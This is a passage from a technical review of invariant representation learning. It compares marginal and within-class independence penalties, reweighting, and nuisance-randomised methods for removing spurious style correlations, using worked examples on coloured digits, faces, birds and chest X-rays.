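The marginal solution's codes are also independent only at the training correlation. If the attributes become uncorrelated, the same codes have a correlation of −0.73. They were independent in training because two dependencies cancelled out, and a correlation shift changes one of them.

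The conditional solution loses one percentage point in training compared with no penalty, because it ignores real but unstable information in x₂. The example makes the attributes easy to separate, since each measurement contains only one attribute plus independent noise. Separating them is harder in images, but the example proves that marginal independence can give a bad result even with perfect optimisation and an exact dependence measure.

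### Accuracy limits for fair and domain-invariant representations

Researchers in algorithmic fairness have studied the same conflict with a protected attribute, such as gender, in place of ink colour. They call independence between the prediction and the attribute *demographic parity*. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if a classifier satisfies demographic parity, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least the *base-rate gap*, the difference between the groups' shares of positive labels.

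If 95% of a group are threes and a classifier labels only 50% of the group "three", it must be wrong on at least 45% of the group. In general, the error rate in a group is at least the difference between the true share of threes and the predicted share. Demographic parity makes the predicted share the same in both groups, so the predicted share cannot match both true shares when they differ. For the digits, the true shares differ by 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so the error rates for the two colours add up to at least 0.9. Their average is therefore at least 45%, which gives the same 55% limit on accuracy, and at least one colour has an error rate of 45% or more.

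*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) contrasts this with *accuracy parity*, which requires only equal error rates in the two groups. A perfect classifier satisfies accuracy parity even if the base rates differ.

Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020) proved in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* that a code independent of a binary attribute A can contain at most H(Y) − Δ · H(A) bits about a binary label Y, where Δ is the base-rate gap. The theorem assumes that the input determines both Y and A, as a coloured digit does. For the digits, the limit is 1 − 0.9 · 1 = 0.1 bits, while identifying the label takes one bit. The three-valued code above reaches this limit, since it identifies the digit in a tenth of the images. They also proved that a code with complete information about the label must contain at least I(A; Y) bits about the attribute, which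 is 0.71 bits here.

In *domain adaptation*, a classifier learns from labelled data in a source domain and is then applied to unlabelled data in a target domain. Many methods look for a representation that has the same distribution in both domains, and so is marginally independent of the domain. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved that with such a representation, the error rates in the two domains add up to at least half the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their label distributions. This measure of difference ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1. If red and green digits are the two domains, the divergence is 0.71, so the errors must add up to at least 0.36. Zhao and Gordon's bound for the same data is much stronger, at 0.9. The domain-adaptation paper states that its own bound is not always the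 tightest.

Its experiments used an adversary with gradient reversal to adapt classifiers between three collections of digits. Accuracy on the target collection rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations, then slowly declined, while training accuracy on the source collection kept rising. The collections contained the ten digits in different proportions, so the decline is consistent with the theorem, but this doesn't prove that the different proportions caused the decline. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods of this kind are "fundamentally flawed" when the label distributions differ.

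Equal label distributions remove this obstacle but don't guarantee success. *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning* (2021) points out that the 2019 bound then becomes zero and no longer excludes anything. The 2019 paper gives an example in which source inputs lie between −1 and 0, with the upper half in class 1, and target inputs lie between 1 and 2, with the lower half in class 1. Adding 1 to the source inputs and subtracting 1 from the target inputs gives both domains the same distribution between 0 and 1. But every point then belongs to class 1 in one domain and class 0 in the other, so any classifier's two error rates add to 100%. A dependence penalty on labelled digits is less prone to this failure, because the conflict would show up in the classification loss during training.

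### Softening the penalty

In practice, λ is finite, so defenders of marginal penalties can reply that a small λ only discourages dependence and lets the encoder keep as much of it as the task needs.

The reply is partly right. Define the *parity gap* as the difference between the shares of red and green images that a classifier labels "three". The colour-only rule has a gap of 1.0, and a perfect classifier has a gap of 0.9. If a network relies on colour so heavily that its gap is 0.97, a penalty that lowers the gap to 0.9 pushes it in the right direction. Below 0.9, further reductions cost accuracy. Zhao and Gordon proved that the two groups' error rates add up to at least the base-rate gap minus the parity gap, so for the digits

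accuracy ≤ 0.55 + (parity gap) / 2.

Lowering the gap from 0.9 to 0.7 therefore reduces accuracy by at least ten percentage points. In the idealised case where training minimises the error rate plus λ times the parity gap, the perfect classifier remains the best solution for any λ below 0.5, because each point removed from the gap lowers accuracy by at least half a point.

Most losses and dependence measures are smoother, so even a small λ can move the best solution. For numerical attributes and squared error, Zhao, Dan and colleagues calculated how much of the label's variance a code can explain when it is allowed to explain only a limited share of the style's variance. If the correlation is 0.8, a code that explains the label completely must also explain at least 64% of the style's variance. Halving that to 32% leaves at least 10% of the label's variance unexplained, and reducing it to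 zero leaves at least 64% unexplained. The first reductions therefore sacrifice much less of the label's variance than the last ones, which favours a small λ over a large one but does not make the penalty's target correct.

Zhao and Gordon's experiment on census data illustrates the trade-off. They trained networks to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, with an adversary that tried to predict gender from the last hidden layer. In the data, 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women earned that much, a base-rate gap of about 0.20.

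| Weight of the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' errors | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5% | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8% | 0.190 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 0.113 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 0.032 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 0.028 |

Raising the weight to 5 removed most of the parity gap and added less than one point of error. Raising it to 50 added another 3.5 points of error and barely narrowed the gap further. Enforcing marginal independence can therefore add little error when the correlation is weak. These figures are weak evidence about data like the digits, where the base-rate gap is 0.9 instead of 0.20.

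A small λ also has a problem in such data, because the penalty can't distinguish dependence caused by a shortcut from the dependence that a correct classifier must have, which is nine times as large on this scale. A weight small enough to preserve the necessary dependence may be too small to remove the shortcut. One could penalise only the dependence above 0.9, but the right threshold changes with the training correlation, and a network can have a gap of exactly 0.9 while still using colour. Still, a moderate marginal penalty has sometimes considerably improved accuracy under correlation shift, as it did for digits with thick and thin strokes. The limits above don't exclude such a gain, because they concern accuracy on data with the training correlation.

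### Where marginal independence is the goal

If label and style are independent in the training data, the conflict disappears. The digit then contains no information about the ink, so a perfect content code is independent of a perfect style code. Whether to rebalance the data to make label and style independent, and whether a penalty then helps, are empirical questions.

Marginal independence is also the right condition when any information about the attribute is harmful, including information that follows from the label. In privacy applications, for example, someone may want to release a code that is useful for one task without revealing a sensitive attribute. A person trying to infer that attribute can use a label correlated with it just as well as a direct trace of it. Conditional independence still allows inference from the label. In the thousand digits, someone given a code that contains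 only the digit can infer the ink correctly 95% of the time.

In fairness applications, demographic parity may itself be the aim, for example when the recorded labels reflect past discrimination and the goal is not to reproduce them accurately. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) bounds how much any decision based on a representation can differ between groups, using how accurately the best classifier can predict the sensitive attribute from that representation. If the bound is low, an organisation can release the representation without needing to know or trust the people who will use it. Lower accuracy on the recorded labels is then an accepted consequence of the policy, whereas it is an error for someone who wants to recognise digits in any ink.

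Even when label and style are correlated, marginal independence can be the right condition for an invariant prediction, depending on how the two are causally related.

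## Independence within each class, and the causal assumptions behind it

On the thousand digits, a correct classifier satisfies conditional independence given the label, and the colour-only rule violates it. The table also includes a rule that reaches the 55% accuracy limit under marginal independence. The last two columns give the mutual information between prediction and ink, in bits:

| Share labelled "three" | Red threes | Green threes | Red eights | Green eights | Whole dataset | Within classes |
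|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect shape rule | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.71 | 0 |
| Colour-only rule | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0.29 |
| A 55% rule | 100% | 100% | 0% | 95% | 0 | 0.09 |

A penalty on the whole-dataset figure favours the 55% rule, and a penalty on the within-class figure favours the shape rule. But a content-only classifier passes the within-class test on only some datasets, depending on how the correlation between label and style arose.

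### Causes of the label and causes of the input

A *causal graph* has arrows from causes to effects. Two variables in it can be dependent only if an open path connects them. If a path runs through a common cause or an intermediate step, holding that variable fixed closes the path. A path through a common effect is already closed, but holding the effect fixed opens it.

Suppose the digits come from two schools, one of which mostly practises threes and mostly uses red pens. The path between the strokes and the ink is

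strokes ← digit ← school → ink.

The path is open over the whole dataset, so even a classifier that sees only the strokes makes predictions that depend statistically on the ink. Holding the digit fixed closes the path, so among threes, for example, neither the strokes nor any prediction based on them alone carries information about the ink.

The correlation could also come from selection, for example if an editor kept mostly red threes and green eights. The path is strokes ← digit → kept ← ink. Because the dataset contains only images that the editor kept, the path is open at "kept". Holding the digit fixed closes it.

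In both cases the label causes the input, because someone meant to write a three and the strokes followed. Predicting a cause from its effect is *anti-causal prediction*. In *causal prediction*, the input causes the label. Veitch and colleagues give the example of predicting from a product review's text whether readers will vote it helpful. The style attribute is the review's tone, positive or negative. If the type of product affects both tone and votes, the path is

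detail → votes ← product → tone.

Votes are a common effect on the path between a review's amount of detail and its tone, so the path is closed and the two are independent. Holding the votes fixed opens the path. If book reviews are mostly positive and get more votes, a vague review that still earned votes is probably about a book, and so probably positive. A predictor that uses only detail is therefore independent of tone across all reviews, but not among helpful reviews.

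Veitch and colleagues prove which condition a counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy in each case:

| What causes what | Source of the correlation | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes input | Common cause, selection or both | Independence given the label |
| Input causes label | Common cause, no selection | Marginal independence |
| Input causes label | Selection, no common cause | Independence given the label, if the correlation is purely spurious |

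The proof first shows that an invariant predictor can use only the part of the input that the style attribute doesn't affect, then uses the paths in the graph to determine when that part is independent of style. If the input causes the label and both a common cause and selection are present, the theorem guarantees neither independence condition.

*Purely spurious* means that once the content and the style attribute are known, the rest of the input adds nothing about the label. Reviews can violate this condition, because enthusiastic reviewers may write longer reviews and readers may find longer reviews more helpful. Tone then affects votes through length, and holding the votes fixed opens a path between tone and detail. An invariant predictor must also ignore any length that comes from enthusiasm, even if length predicts votes equally well everywhere. Veitch and colleagues therefore limit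 their claim that invariance gives the best worst-case performance under correlation shift. They prove this for cases where the correlation is purely spurious and every style occurs with at least two labels, with further conditions when the input causes the label.

The direction of causation depends on the label as well as the input. Veitch and colleagues use Amazon reviews for both kinds of task. A product's category influences what reviewers write, while helpfulness votes result from what they wrote. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) treats sentiment classification as anti-causal because the writer's sentiment produces the words. If the label were instead a reader's judgement of the text, the text would cause the label.

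For many recognition tasks, one can rule out marginal independence without knowing the causal direction, because a perfect classifier violates it whenever label and style are correlated. Marginal independence can therefore be right only when the content leaves some uncertainty about the label, as when the detail in a review doesn't fully predict the votes it receives.

### What the wrong condition costs

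On the digits, marginal independence limits accuracy to 55%, while independence within classes allows 100%. The opposite mistake is less obvious. Take 1,000 reviews, half detailed and half vague. In each half, 250 reviews are positive and about books, and 250 are negative and about clothing. A review has a 10% chance of being voted helpful, plus 40 percentage points if it is detailed and another 40 if it is about a book. The numbers of helpful reviews are:

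| | Positive (books) | Negative (clothing) |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 225 of 250 | 125 of 250 |
| Vague | 125 of 250 | 25 of 250 |

A content-only rule that predicts "helpful" for every detailed review is right 70% of the time. It predicts "helpful" for half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, so it satisfies marginal independence. Among helpful reviews, however, it predicts "helpful" for 225 of 350 positive ones (64%) and 125 of 150 negative ones (83%). A within-class penalty would count this difference as dependence on tone, although the rule never uses tone.

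Among predictors that use detail and tone and satisfy the within-class condition, the most accurate one predicts "helpful" for 16% of vague positive reviews and "unhelpful" for 16% of detailed negative ones. The penalty has made this predictor depend on tone, but its training accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because it is 70%, the same as the content-only rule's. If book reviews become negative and clothing reviews positive, the predictor's accuracy falls to 64%, while the content-only rule's stays at 70%.

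Veitch and colleagues tested the within-class and marginal penalties on text with BERT, a language model from 2018. In one anti-causal task, they added one of two meaningless suffixes to common words and made the choice of suffix correlate with the product rating. Swapping the suffix changed 1.4% of predictions under the best within-class penalty and 2.8% under the best marginal penalty. The marginal penalty could also make the predicted probabilities insensitive to the suffix, but only at very low accuracy.

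In another anti-causal task, predicting whether a review's product was tagged as clothing, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to swaps between positive and negative adjectives. When the task was to predict helpfulness instead, the marginal penalty gave the most stable accuracy under correlation shift. These results match the theorem, though Veitch and colleagues partly built the causal structure into the helpfulness data. They created the correlation by requiring different numbers of votes for positive and negative reviews to count as helpful.

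### Why common causes, selection and mediators can be treated alike

In the ten-class version of Coloured MNIST, researchers choose each colour according to the digit, so the label causes the style attribute, which in turn changes the image. This makes the style attribute a *mediator*, a variable through which one variable affects another. Veitch and colleagues' anti-causal graph has no arrow from label to style, so it doesn't cover this. *DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2026) includes this case in its *Standard Anti-Causal Model*.

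In this model, the label causes the image, and a predictor computes its output from the image. Style attributes can be common causes of label and image, variables on paths that selection has opened, or mediators. To see what a predictor relies on, take the share of threes it labels "three" minus the share of eights it labels "three". Kavak and colleagues split this difference into parts:

- The *stable effect* is what remains if the digit changes but the style attributes keep their values.
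- The *indirect effect* passes through mediators.
- The *spurious effect* comes from common causes and selection.

The colour-only rule labels 95% of threes and 5% of eights as "three", a difference of 0.9. If the two schools caused the correlation, all of this difference is spurious, because writing an eight instead of a three in the same ink wouldn't change the prediction. If a researcher chose the ink to match the digit, all of it is indirect. The perfect shape rule has a difference of 1, and all of that difference is stable.

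Kavak and colleagues call a predictor *causally stable* if its indirect and spurious effects are zero. They prove that independence from all the style attributes given the label is sufficient for this. For a common cause such as the school's ink, the spurious effect is, up to its sign,

Σ P(predicts "three" | three, ink) · [P(ink | eight) − P(ink | three)],

summed over the two inks. If predictions are independent of ink among threes, the first factor is the same for red and green and can be moved outside the sum. The probabilities in the brackets then add up to 1 − 1 = 0. The indirect effect cancels in the same way, because the probability of a prediction given the label doesn't depend on the mediator either. One can therefore apply the same penalty without knowing which mechanism produced the correlation.

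This doesn't contradict Veitch and colleagues' distinction between common causes and selection. That distinction matters only when the input causes the label, which the Standard Anti-Causal Model excludes. Kavak and colleagues' result also doesn't establish which mediators are style. For example, a patient with severe pneumonia may be too ill to stand, so staff take the X-ray in bed. The patient's position then carries information about the disease, but a hospital with different routines might position the same patient differently. Kavak and colleagues let users leave a mediator out of the penalty if they consider its information reliable.

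A predictor that gives every image the same label is also causally stable. In one of Veitch and colleagues' experiments, too strong a penalty produced such a predictor, with a worst-group accuracy of zero. Kavak and colleagues therefore combine the condition with the ordinary training loss. They prove that when a classifier meets the condition, the stable effect equals the whole difference in its predictions between the classes, so the classifier can distinguish the classes only through that effect.

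### Rebalancing restores marginal independence

Reweighting the training images can remove the correlation that makes a correct classifier violate marginal independence. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, give each image the weight

P(label) · P(style) / P(label, style).

For the digits, the weight is 0.25 / 0.475 ≈ 0.53 for majority examples and 0.25 / 0.025 = 10 for minority examples. Each of the four groups then has a total weight of 250. By weight, the perfect shape rule labels half of the red images and half of the green images "three", so it satisfies marginal independence.

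The same holds for any classifier whose predictions are independent of ink within each class. The share of images in one colour that it labels "three" is

P("three" | colour) = Σ P("three" | digit) · P(digit | colour),

summed over the two digits. After rebalancing, P(digit | colour) is ½ for both colours, so nothing on the right depends on colour.

Makar and colleagues prove that the best predictor on data rebalanced by weighting uses only the content, and that no other predictor with stable performance does better under correlation shift. They assume that the label and the style attribute cause the image but not each other, and that the image contains the content in full. Under these assumptions, a marginal penalty on the weighted data removes no information that the best predictor uses. Without the weights, the same penalty gives biased results.

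Makar and D'Amour (2022) point out in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* that marginal independence is a weaker condition than independence within each class, even on balanced data. For example, a classifier might label as "three" 90% of red threes, 70% of green threes, 10% of red eights and 30% of green eights. On balanced data, it labels half of the images of each colour "three", which satisfies marginal independence, but it labels red threes correctly more often than green threes.

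This classifier is right on 80% of majority examples and 80% of minority examples, so by the formula in the first section its accuracy stays at 80% when the usual pairing becomes weaker or reverses. With two equally common classes, the difference between these two accuracies, M − m, equals the parity gap on the balanced data, which is the share of red images the classifier labels "three" minus the share of green images it labels "three". The two accuracies are therefore equal exactly when the parity gap is zero.

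But the formula covers only changes in p, the share of images with the usual pairing. If every new digit is green, accuracy falls to 70%. Independence within each class prevents this drop. Makar and D'Amour prove that it keeps the average loss constant no matter how the proportions of styles change within each class, as long as each class stays as common as it was in training and the images for each combination of class and style stay the same in kind.

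Neither condition protects a classifier against a change in how common the classes are. Suppose a three is four times as likely as an eight to produce a particular ambiguous set of strokes. If threes and eights are equally common, the digit is a three with 80% probability. If only 10% of digits are threes and the rest are eights, the probability is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 31%, so the best prediction for the same strokes and ink becomes an eight.

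### When the premises fail

If every three is red and every eight is green, the data lack overlap because colour doesn't vary within either class. Any prediction is then independent of colour given the label, so the within-class penalty is zero for both the colour-only rule and the shape rule. Rebalancing can't help because there are no green threes to reweight. A marginal penalty doesn't separate the rules either, since both make the same predictions on every training image. Kavak and colleagues conclude that removing the bias in this case is generally impossible without further guidance.

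Small batches can cause the same problem even when the whole dataset has overlap. If 5% of threes are green, a batch with 25 threes has a 28% chance (0.95²⁵) of containing no green ones. Such a batch provides no information on whether the classifier's predictions for threes depend on ink color.

An attribute that nobody recorded can also remain a shortcut. Suppose 95% of threes are on lined paper and 95% of eights on plain paper, whatever the ink. The output of a classifier that uses only the paper is independent of ink within each class, so the penalty for ink doesn't affect it. Kavak and colleagues tested a milder case with computer-generated shapes whose size was correlated with both their horizontal and vertical position. A network penalised for dependence on both positions became almost insensitive to them. Penalising only horizontal position made the network less sensitive to both than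 an unpenalised one, but some dependence remained.

The condition can be too strict as well. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their penalties discard useful information when content and style share a common cause, such as a hasty writer who also prefers green ink. Makar and D'Amour note that label and style can also interact. For example, a heart condition looks very different in a child's electrocardiogram than in an adult's, so a classifier may need different evidence for each age group.

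Suppose all red digits are legible, but a fifth of the green ones are too pale to read. A classifier that guesses at random on the pale ones is right on 100% of red digits and 90% of green ones, so it violates the within-class condition. Since it can't do better on the green digits, it can satisfy the condition only by misclassifying a tenth of the red ones. A penalty that enforces the condition would therefore hold accuracy at 90% for any mix of red and green digits. Without the penalty, accuracy would vary with the mix, but it would be at least 90%, and higher if any digits were red.

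According to Kavak and colleagues, *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) makes a related objection, giving examples where the most informative representation must depend on style. They reply that they constrain only the final prediction, so earlier layers can still use style to extract the content. That is a good reason to apply the penalty to the prediction rather than to a content code, but it doesn't help with the pale digits, because there the prediction itself has to get worse. Kavak and colleagues accept this in exchange for stability.

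### Predictions can still change when the ink changes

Even when all these premises hold, independence within classes doesn't determine the prediction for any single image, as the faint digits in the first section illustrate. Fawkes and Evans show how much it leaves undetermined when the style attribute and the prediction each have two values.

The threes fall into four types, according to what a classifier would answer in each ink. Some would get "three" in either ink, some "eight" in either ink, some "three" only in red, and some "three" only in green. Each digit appears in just one ink, so we can measure how often the classifier answers "three" in red and in green, but not how many digits are of each type.

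Suppose it answers "three" for 90% of red threes and 90% of green threes. The digits that get "three" only in red must then be as common as those that get it only in green. Call this share s:

| Type of three | Share |
|---|---|
| Always "three" | 90% − s |
| Always "eight" | 10% − s |
| "Three" only in red | s |
| "Three" only in green | s |

Since no share can be negative, s lies between 0 and 10%. Repainting changes the prediction for a share 2s of the threes, so between 80% and 100% of predictions stay the same. If the classifier predicts "three" half the time in each ink, s can be as high as 50%, and repainting might change every prediction. So independence alone does not guarantee any minimum level of invariance.

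Exact invariance requires s = 0. Fawkes and Evans prove that among discrete causal models satisfying the independence conditions, those with exact invariance have measure zero, so a model drawn at random would almost never have it. This is limited evidence about trained networks, because training doesn't draw a model at random and a very small s may be good enough in practice.

Accuracy also limits s. With two classes, repainting a digit can change its prediction only if the classifier is wrong about that digit in one of the two inks. If a classifier is 90% accurate in every group, repainting can therefore change at most 20% of its predictions. The classifier of faint digits reaches this limit. At 99% accuracy, the limit is 2%. These limits assume that the classifier would have the same error rate on red threes repainted green as on the existing green threes, which may be false if the two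 groups differ in other ways.

The within-class condition makes this limit useful because it prevents errors from concentrating in the rare groups. An overall training accuracy of 95% is weak evidence by itself that a classifier ignores colour, since the colour-only rule achieves it and changes its answer whenever someone repaints a digit. If a classifier with 95% accuracy also satisfies the condition, it has the same error rate on red threes as on green threes, and the same is true for eights. Repainting can then change at most 10% of its predictions on the training data.

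Fawkes and Evans also prove that independence within each class is equivalent to a weaker form of invariance, *distributional invariance*, if holding the label fixed closes every non-causal path between ink and prediction. Among threes, repainting wouldn't change the overall distribution of predictions, although individual predictions might swap. This is enough for a hospital that wants equal detection rates for men and women, but a patient who wants to know whether their own diagnosis would have been the same needs exact invariance.

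For almost all discrete causal models, a predictor can be exactly invariant only if the style attribute affects none of its inputs. Coloured digits are an exception because repainting changes the value of every inked pixel but not which pixels have ink, so a classifier can recover the strokes exactly. A patient's sex affects an X-ray in ways that are harder to separate from the disease, and a useful predictor that is exactly invariant to sex may not exist.

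## Methods that condition on the label, and their results

To enforce independence within each class, a training algorithm has to compare threes with threes and eights with eights, even when a batch contains only two or three green threes. Some methods make these comparisons directly. Others reweight the data until label and style are uncorrelated, so that comparing images across classes no longer penalises a correct classifier.

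### Shuffling codes within a class

Funke and colleagues use a content code, a style code and a linear classifier on each. They measure dependence with a *discriminator*, a network that receives a content code and a style code and predicts whether both came from the same image. On the red and green digits, a training step works as follows:

1. Select the threes in the batch. Each three's content code and its own style code form a real pair.
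2. Shuffle the style codes among the threes to make shuffled pairs.
3. Train the discriminator to tell real pairs from shuffled ones, given the class.
4. Update the encoder so that the discriminator fails, while the two linear classifiers still predict digit and colour.
5. Do the same for the eights, then for the red images and for the green ones.

Shuffling within a digit keeps colour out of the content code, and shuffling within a colour keeps the digit out of the style code.

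The shuffle has to stay within a class. Suppose the content code is exactly the digit and the style code is exactly the ink. If the shuffle covers the whole dataset, 50% of the shuffled pairs are unusual combinations, compared with 5% of the real ones. An ideal discriminator then classifies 72.5% of pairs correctly, and the encoder incurs a penalty even though both codes are correct. Shuffling only among threes changes nothing, because all threes have the same content code, so the discriminator does no better than chance.

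If the content code contains the ink instead, the two codes of a real pair always agree among threes, while 9.5% of the shuffled pairs disagree, so the ideal discriminator is right 54.8% of the time. The penalty therefore discourages this, but the signal is weak because so few threes are green.

The method works only for attributes with separate categories, and it takes more computation as the number of attributes and values grows. The marginal version needs one shuffle regardless of how many attributes and values there are.

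The first image experiment used two handwritten digits side by side, each a 3 or an 8, and the network had to classify both. In the most strongly correlated training set, the correlation between the digits was 0.9, which means they matched in 95% of images if 3s and 8s were equally common. Patches covered parts of the digits, because a network given two clear digits gains little by inferring one from the other. The patches were grey because black ones would have blended into the background and could have turned an 8 into a clean 3. Both attributes are digits, so neither is easier to extract. The experiment therefore tests whether a penalty can make a network stop using useful but unstable information, not whether it can overcome a tendency to rely on easy features.

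Funke and colleagues report accuracy only in graphs. With the conditional penalty, accuracy stayed nearly constant as the test correlation changed. It fell with the marginal penalty and with no penalty.

They also tried the conditional penalty on the CelebA photographs in which sex and smiling had a correlation of 0.8, where the marginal penalty had mostly moved errors from the rare combinations to the common ones. With the conditional penalty, the network was wrong on 25% of non-smiling men (49% without a penalty), 19% of smiling women, and 9% of each common combination. Its average error, with the four combinations weighted equally, was about 16%, compared with 22% for the marginal penalty.

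Conditioning the penalty on the label weakens the shortcut but does not remove it. The error rate is still 13 percentage points higher on rare combinations than on common ones, compared with about 37 points without a penalty. With the marginal penalty, the gap is smaller but reversed, and the error rate is 7.5 points higher on common combinations. Choosing a method only by how stable its accuracy is would therefore favor the marginal penalty, even though it is less accurate.

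Some direct evidence also points to cleaner codes. Funke and colleagues reduced each code to a single number and scored the codes on images where sex and smiling were uncorrelated. The mutual-information score, where lower is better, averaged 0.30 without a penalty, 0.11 with the marginal penalty and 0.04 with the conditional one.

The method can also use incomplete labels, because shuffling among smiling faces requires only the label for smiling. The full training set had 10,260 photographs, each with both labels. When Funke and colleagues reduced the number of labels per attribute in steps down to 513, the conditional penalty still did better than the alternatives under correlation shift. They also chose its learning rates on validation images that had the same correlation as the training set, so it did not depend on a balanced validation set. However, the encoder was a small three-layer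 network, and the photographs were only 64 pixels wide.

### Weighting the data before penalising it

Makar and colleagues avoid dividing the batch by class. They use the rebalancing weights described earlier in both parts of the loss:

1. Compute the classification loss with each image's weight.
2. Compute the MMD between the representations of red images and those of green images, with the same weights.
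3. Minimise the weighted loss plus α times the squared MMD.

The weights change what the penalty measures. For example, a correct content code could be 0 for every three and 1 for every eight. Without weights, 95% of the red codes are 0 and 95% of the green codes are 1, which gives a squared MMD of 0.64 with a Gaussian kernel of width 1. A code that contains only the ink has 0.79, so the unweighted penalty is only slightly lower for the correct code than for the shortcut. With weights, half of the codes of each colour are 0, so the squared MMD of the correct code drops to zero, while that of the ink code stays at 0.79.

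Weights alone would remove the incentive to use ink if the dataset were unlimited. In a finite dataset they make training noisy, because a few images carry much of the total weight. By a standard formula, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares, the thousand weighted digits are equivalent to about 190 unweighted ones. Makar and colleagues add the penalty to reduce this noise. They also prove that the penalty limits how much a correlation shift can raise the loss. If the label can be computed from the representation and the MMD on balanced data is at most τ, then under some technical conditions the average loss after any such shift exceeds the loss on balanced data by less than 2τ.

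A network can make the MMD small on its training images while the MMD on new images stays large. Makar and colleagues therefore choose settings in two steps. They discard every candidate whose weighted MMD on held-out data differs significantly from zero, then pick the best performer among the rest. This procedure can still keep a candidate whose representation contains style, because a noisy MMD estimate may not differ significantly from zero.

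Their version of Waterbirds contains only gulls and warblers, with 90% of birds on the matching background and 1% of labels flipped. They replaced photographs of ambiguous backgrounds, such as small ponds that mostly reflect trees, with altered copies of clear ones. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 in 20 simulations and tested it on data with several different correlations between bird and background.

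The AUROC results appear in plots, without listed values. The weighted penalty did best, and its lead was largest where the test correlation differed most from the training correlation. An unweighted penalty produced a fairly stable but poor classifier, as expected from the accuracy limit on marginal independence. Most of the gain came from using the weights during training rather than only when choosing settings. The main ranking also held on the original backgrounds.

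In a second experiment, the networks had to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the style attribute. Makar and colleagues removed X-rays of healthy women until 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. They averaged the AUROC over five runs:

| Method | Training correlation | No correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights without a penalty | 0.86 | 0.69 |
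| MMD penalty without weights | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| MMD penalty within each class | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| MMD penalty with weights | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The weighted penalty has the best score after the shift, but that score is ten points lower than before the shift, so the network still uses sex. The within-class penalty loses only two points but is less accurate throughout. The ERM baseline looks weak because it scored 15 points below the weighted network, with a standard error of more than six points, on data like its training data, where ordinary training should do well. The weighted penalty's six-point advantage over weights without a penalty is therefore more informative than its 13-point advantage over ERM.

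The poor result for the within-class penalty seems to conflict with the theory, which favours independence within each class. Makar and colleagues attribute the result to batch size. If 10% of images are positive, a batch of 16 contains about two positive images, and comparing the two styles within so few images makes the penalty hard to estimate, even if the theory is right. Their tests on Waterbirds support this explanation, since the within-class version was far less accurate than the weighted one at a batch size of 16.

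### Randomising the style attribute

*Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* introduces Nuisance-Randomized Distillation (NuRD), which also starts by breaking the link between label and style but then imposes a different condition. The *nuisance-randomised distribution* is what the data would look like if label and style were drawn independently and everything else stayed the same. For the digits, threes and eights would be red equally often.

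One version of NuRD trains a generative model to produce an image for a given label and style, then draws the label and style independently. The other weights each image by P(label) / P(label | style), the same weight Makar and colleagues use. This form is practical because a network can estimate P(label | style) from part of the image. In the chest X-ray experiment, the style attribute was the set of patches outside the lungs, so nobody had to record which marker or scanner setting made those patches predictive.

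NuRD's second step is to find a representation r such that label and style are independent given r on the randomised data. Within-class independence instead requires r and style to be independent given the label.

An example from the paper shows why randomising alone may not be enough. The label y has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the style attribute is z = a · y + noise. The input consists of two measurements that mix them:

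x₁ = y − z + noise

x₂ = y + z + noise.

The noise variances are 0.5 for z, 1.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. In training a is 1, and a correlation shift changes a. The sum x₁ + x₂ cancels the style attribute and leaves 2y plus noise. The table gives the share of the label's variance that the best prediction from each method explains, calculated from these equations:

| Prediction of y | a = 1 (training) | a = −1 | a = −3 |
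|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training: 0.10x₁ + 0.41x₂ | 82% | 22% | −114% |
| Randomised data: 0.30x₁ + 0.38x₂ | 74% | 63% | 46% |
| Randomised data, using only x₁ + x₂ | 67% | 67% | 67% |

A negative figure means that the prediction is worse than always answering with the average label. On randomised data, z alone does not help to predict y, but it does help to interpret x₁ and x₂. The best prediction from x₁ and x₂ on that data gives more weight to x₂, which is less noisy, so some of the style attribute remains in the prediction. NuRD's condition excludes this prediction because knowing z as well would improve it, but the condition allows x₁ + x₂.

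The paper proves that fitting a predictor on the randomised data, using any representation that meets the condition, gives at least as high a log-likelihood under every correlation as predicting from the label frequencies alone. Log-likelihood also penalises overconfidence. If one of these representations contains all the information about the label that the others do, then the one most informative about the label on the randomised data is the best choice under every correlation. NuRD therefore maximises information about the label while penalising any further information that style adds. For example, the number of legs would be enough to tell cows from penguins.

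This condition works better than within-class independence in the previous section's example, where a fifth of the green digits were too pale to read. A representation with the values "three", "eight" and "unreadable" satisfies the condition, because an unreadable digit is equally likely to be a three or an eight, and knowing that it is green doesn't change those odds. NuRD therefore doesn't have to misclassify legible red digits to match the green ones. Accuracy then varies with the share of green digits, which Kavak and colleagues would count as instability.

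NuRD also doesn't guarantee a representation that contains only content. If every digit is legible, a representation containing both the shape and the ink meets the condition, since the shape already determines the label and the ink adds no information about it. In that case, only the randomised data discourage the shortcut.

The paper tests NuRD on simulated normal distributions, coloured MNIST, Waterbirds and chest X-rays, and reports that it could predict pneumonia from the X-rays despite strong spurious correlations. *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022), which uses the reweighting version, cautions that a model trained under a statistical constraint may still do poorly after a shift, because of problems with optimisation and generalisation.

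### Conditional distance correlation

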